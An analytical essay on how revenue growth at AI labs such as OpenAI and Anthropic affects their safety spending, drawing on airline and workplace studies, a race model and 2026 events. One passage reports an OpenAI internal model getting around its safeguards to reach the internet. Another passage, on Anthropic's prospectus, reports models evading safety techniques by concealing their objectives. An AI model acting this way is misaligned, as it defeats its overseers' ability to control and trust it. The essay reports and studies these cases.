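In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years. The amount was fixed because it didn't include compute OpenAI secured later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has grown 3× a year. If its compute grew at that rate after the promise, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 0.7% of the total three years later.

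In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it even 20%. The people also said that OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%.

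OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in 2024, so weak sales do not explain the broken pledge. Growth may even have contributed to it, because serving ChatGPT's new users also took chips.

### Four routes from revenue to safety

Revenue could affect a safety budget in at least four ways, and fast growth does not help on all of them.

| Route | If revenue grows fast | If revenue grows slowly |
|---|---|---|
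| Spare money | The lab can afford more of everything, including safety | Safety competes with other work for a smaller budget |
| Fixed compute payments | Payments take a falling share of revenue | Payments squeeze staff and research |
| Cost of delay | Each month of delay gives up more revenue, though a lab with a long lead can better afford it | Delay costs less, unless the lab is trying to catch up |
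| Outside shareholders | Contented investors leave managers alone, but the share price depends on growth continuing | Investors press for cuts to anything that does not raise profit |

Anthropic's accounts show how much a revenue shortfall could cut into other spending when compute payments are fixed. In the third quarter, it spent $9.9 billion on compute and $4.6 billion on other things, excluding non-cash costs. If revenue had been 10% lower and Anthropic could not have cut its compute, it would have had to cut the other costs by 37% to keep the same operating result. It would not have needed to make those cuts, because it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of the quarter. OpenAI, whose revenue covers less than half of its costs, has much less protection against a shortfall.

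If sales disappoint, a lab could also give safety researchers the chips its customers aren't using, at almost no extra cost because it must pay for them anyway. But the researchers who want to build better models will ask for the same chips, and they can argue that their work will bring customers back.

### Evidence from airlines and workplaces

Other industries offer some evidence on how spare money and fixed payments affect safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins a year earlier. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly the smaller ones. An operating margin five percentage points higher was associated with roughly 5% fewer accidents the following year. Because profit was measured first, the accidents could not have caused the low profits, but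 bad management could have caused both.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, came closer to isolating the effect of money on safety. They used injury records from US workplaces in the 2000s and looked for changes in companies' finances that were unrelated to safety. One was a 2004 law that temporarily cut the tax on profits brought home from abroad, which gave some companies extra cash. Injury rates fell when companies received windfalls, and rose with debt and after losses of cash. Companies with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so those that cut safety spending because they were short of cash may well have hurt their shareholders.

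The direction of these effects probably holds for AI labs, but the size probably doesn't. An airline can see from its own and its rivals' records what poor maintenance leads to, and regulators and insurers push it to act. A lab that underspends on preventing a catastrophe may see no effect until one happens, which makes this spending easier to cut. On the other hand, airlines and factories mostly know which measures work, while a lab that doubles its spending on alignment research may not get twice as much safety.

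Both studies are also about profit and cash, whereas hypergrowth is about revenue. OpenAI's revenue grew very fast in the third quarter, but the company lost more money than in the second, so by Rose's measure it looks like an airline in financial trouble.

### The price of a month

Some safety measures cost money, and others delay a model's training or release. A lab that waits a month gives up whatever the model would have earned in that time.

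Anthropic's revenue grew about 9% a month between mid-August and mid-October. If delaying a new model by a month postponed all later revenue growth by a month, revenue would be about 8% lower for as long as growth continued at that pace. At October's run rate of $81 billion, that is $6.7 billion a year, about four times the estimated yearly cost of the compute for safety research. If revenue were growing only 2% a month, the same delay would cost $1.6 billion a year. These estimates are high because Anthropic would keep gaining customers for its existing models during the delay, but they leave out any customers lost to a rival.

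Fast revenue growth gives a lab more money for safety, but it also increases the revenue the lab loses by delaying a release. This should lead labs to favour measures such as hiring reviewers or running more classifiers over holding a model back. If only more time can reduce the main dangers, risk could grow even as the safety budget does.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) analyses the effect of rivals using a model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (its AI is certain to cause a disaster) to 1 (its AI is certain to be safe). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

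A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore accepts defeat as long as

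s ≤ Δ ÷ e

and the leader chooses the highest level of safety that meets this condition. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, it chooses 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. If its lead were twice as long, it could be completely safe.

When teams know only their own capability, each chooses s = c ÷ (1 + e(n − 1)). When they don't know even their own capability, they all choose s = μ ÷ (ne). In every case, s cannot exceed 1. The table shows the probability of disaster calculated from these formulas, with e = 1 and μ = 4.

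| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk, while a higher μ lowers it by making skill matter more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams information also raised the risk. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing gains less from doing so on average.

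In this model, revenue affects safety spending by changing how far the leader is ahead. If two labs' revenue and compute both double, neither gains on the other, and nothing in the model implies that either will be more careful. If only the leader's revenue doubles, its lead may lengthen, which would let it spend more on safety without falling behind.

The model differs greatly from the present market. It describes a single race with one winner, while labs release new AI models every few months and share the customers. It also leaves out regulators and agreements between teams. Teams in the model have no budget and can increase safety only by giving up speed.

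In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) added a budget that labs divide between safety and performance, and a government that can subsidise their compute. A large enough subsidy to one lab can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because that lab can outspend its rivals on performance and still have money left for safety. Subsidising a lab that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually makes a disaster less likely too. But if the lab is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely, because its rivals respond by spending less on safety.

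Revenue from customers should work much like such a subsidy. In the model, the argument that the world is safer if the most careful lab grows fastest therefore holds only in some cases, depending on how much more careful that lab is and how far ahead it gets.

### Outside shareholders

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that US companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, probably because managers who were about to miss a target raised workloads and cut spending, including spending on safety.

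Anthropic has faced such targets only since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its structure limits what shareholders can do about a missed target. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Anthropic told investors that a trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects most of the board. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust serves good corporate governance more than AI safety.

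Shareholders who can't outvote a company's founders can still influence it through the share price. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and will probably need to sell more shares to pay for compute, so its managers have reason to care about the price. Founders' control also protects safety only as long as the founders want to protect it.

### What the labs did in 2026

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

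Anthropic weakened the commitment in a quarter when its revenue grew 132%, which would be odd if spare money were the main influence on safety. The cost of delay fits the decision much better, given the reason Kaplan gave and how unusually expensive a pause would have been. But changing a promise does not show that Anthropic cut its safety budget.

Both labs have since delayed training anyway. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the main training of its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of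 advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The next day the shares were still above $110, close to their price when trading began. Shareholders did not stop the delay and do not seem to have punished the company for it, but a few weeks is only a mild test of their patience. They might react differently if a rival used the time to take Anthropic's customers.

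Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model for over a month to make the model harder to steal, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*. The company also warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, and that its directors' wider duties might conflict with shareholders' financial interests.

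The prospectus also gives reasons safety may become more expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. The models also do a growing share of Anthropic's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. If safety becomes harder, devoting a constant share of compute to it would achieve less each year.

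Critics doubt that Anthropic will bear the costs of safety when they become large. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would admit outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

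Anthropic's later delay partly answers the critics, because it shows that the company will accept some disadvantage without waiting for its rivals. Mowshowitz had expected the opposite. But the delay is short, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

### Whether safety pays for itself

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes competition differently, as a "Race to the Top" in which a lab that adopts a responsible practice attracts talented staff and sometimes customers, and its rivals copy the practice to keep up. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He acknowledges that commercial competition also pushes standards down.

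Business customers have reasons to pay for some kinds of safety. A bank that lets an AI agent into its systems wants one that follows instructions, keeps data private and is hard for criminals to hijack. Spending on these features is partly product spending, so it should grow with sales.

Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against disasters that would mostly hurt other people. Liability provides only part of the missing incentive, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the expected loss to its shareholders is at most $15 billion. Insurance would not cover the rest either. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

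In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's revenue then grew 144% in the second quarter, so it could evidently afford the refusal. But coding agents explain so much of the growth that it is impossible to tell whether the dispute won or lost private customers, which limits its use as a test of whether principles reduce sales.

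Amodei also argues that the Race to the Top works better for a leading company, which fits the race model's result that a longer lead allows more safety. But he recognises that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A lab must spend heavily on capability to get and keep a lead, so it may never feel able to use that lead for safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. The November delay is one public example, but outsiders cannot easily check how many others there are.

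### Common rules

A rule that applies to every lab removes much of the disadvantage of delay, because no lab falls behind the others by waiting. Amodei's outline for US legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and government power over the pace of the most advanced development. He suggests that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

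Lotz reports that Anthropic, acting on its own, will experiment with a shorter wait of 14 days between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 roughly indicates how much competition restrains a lab that says it wants to slow down, though Anthropic may also want to test the idea before extending the wait.

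Amodei's proposals have become stricter over the year. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that requiring labs to be transparent was no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing, and predicted that others would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made that accusation about the November plan, calling it "regulatory capture".

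That charge has some basis, since a company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue can pay for audits more easily than a start-up can. Some bills exempt labs with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden. The charge applies less to the proposed waiting periods than to the audits, because the fastest-growing labs would lose the most by waiting.

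Others object that Anthropic's proposals are too weak. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft of the company's bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

A rule about the pace of research is useful only if outsiders can check it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log what each chip is doing and publish the totals. In their example, a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, and customers then get 51%. They argue that good auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if labs tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to confirm a cut of this size, but it would be less useful for enforcing a minimum level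 of safety research, which takes perhaps 4% of Anthropic's total compute.

Under such a rule, a lab that has been turning customers away for lack of chips could serve them with compute taken from research, so its revenue might rise at first. Later, its sales could grow more slowly if customers had to wait longer for better models. If the lab had signed compute contracts expecting fast growth, it would then have to pay for them from less revenue than it had planned for, unless its suppliers agreed to change the terms.
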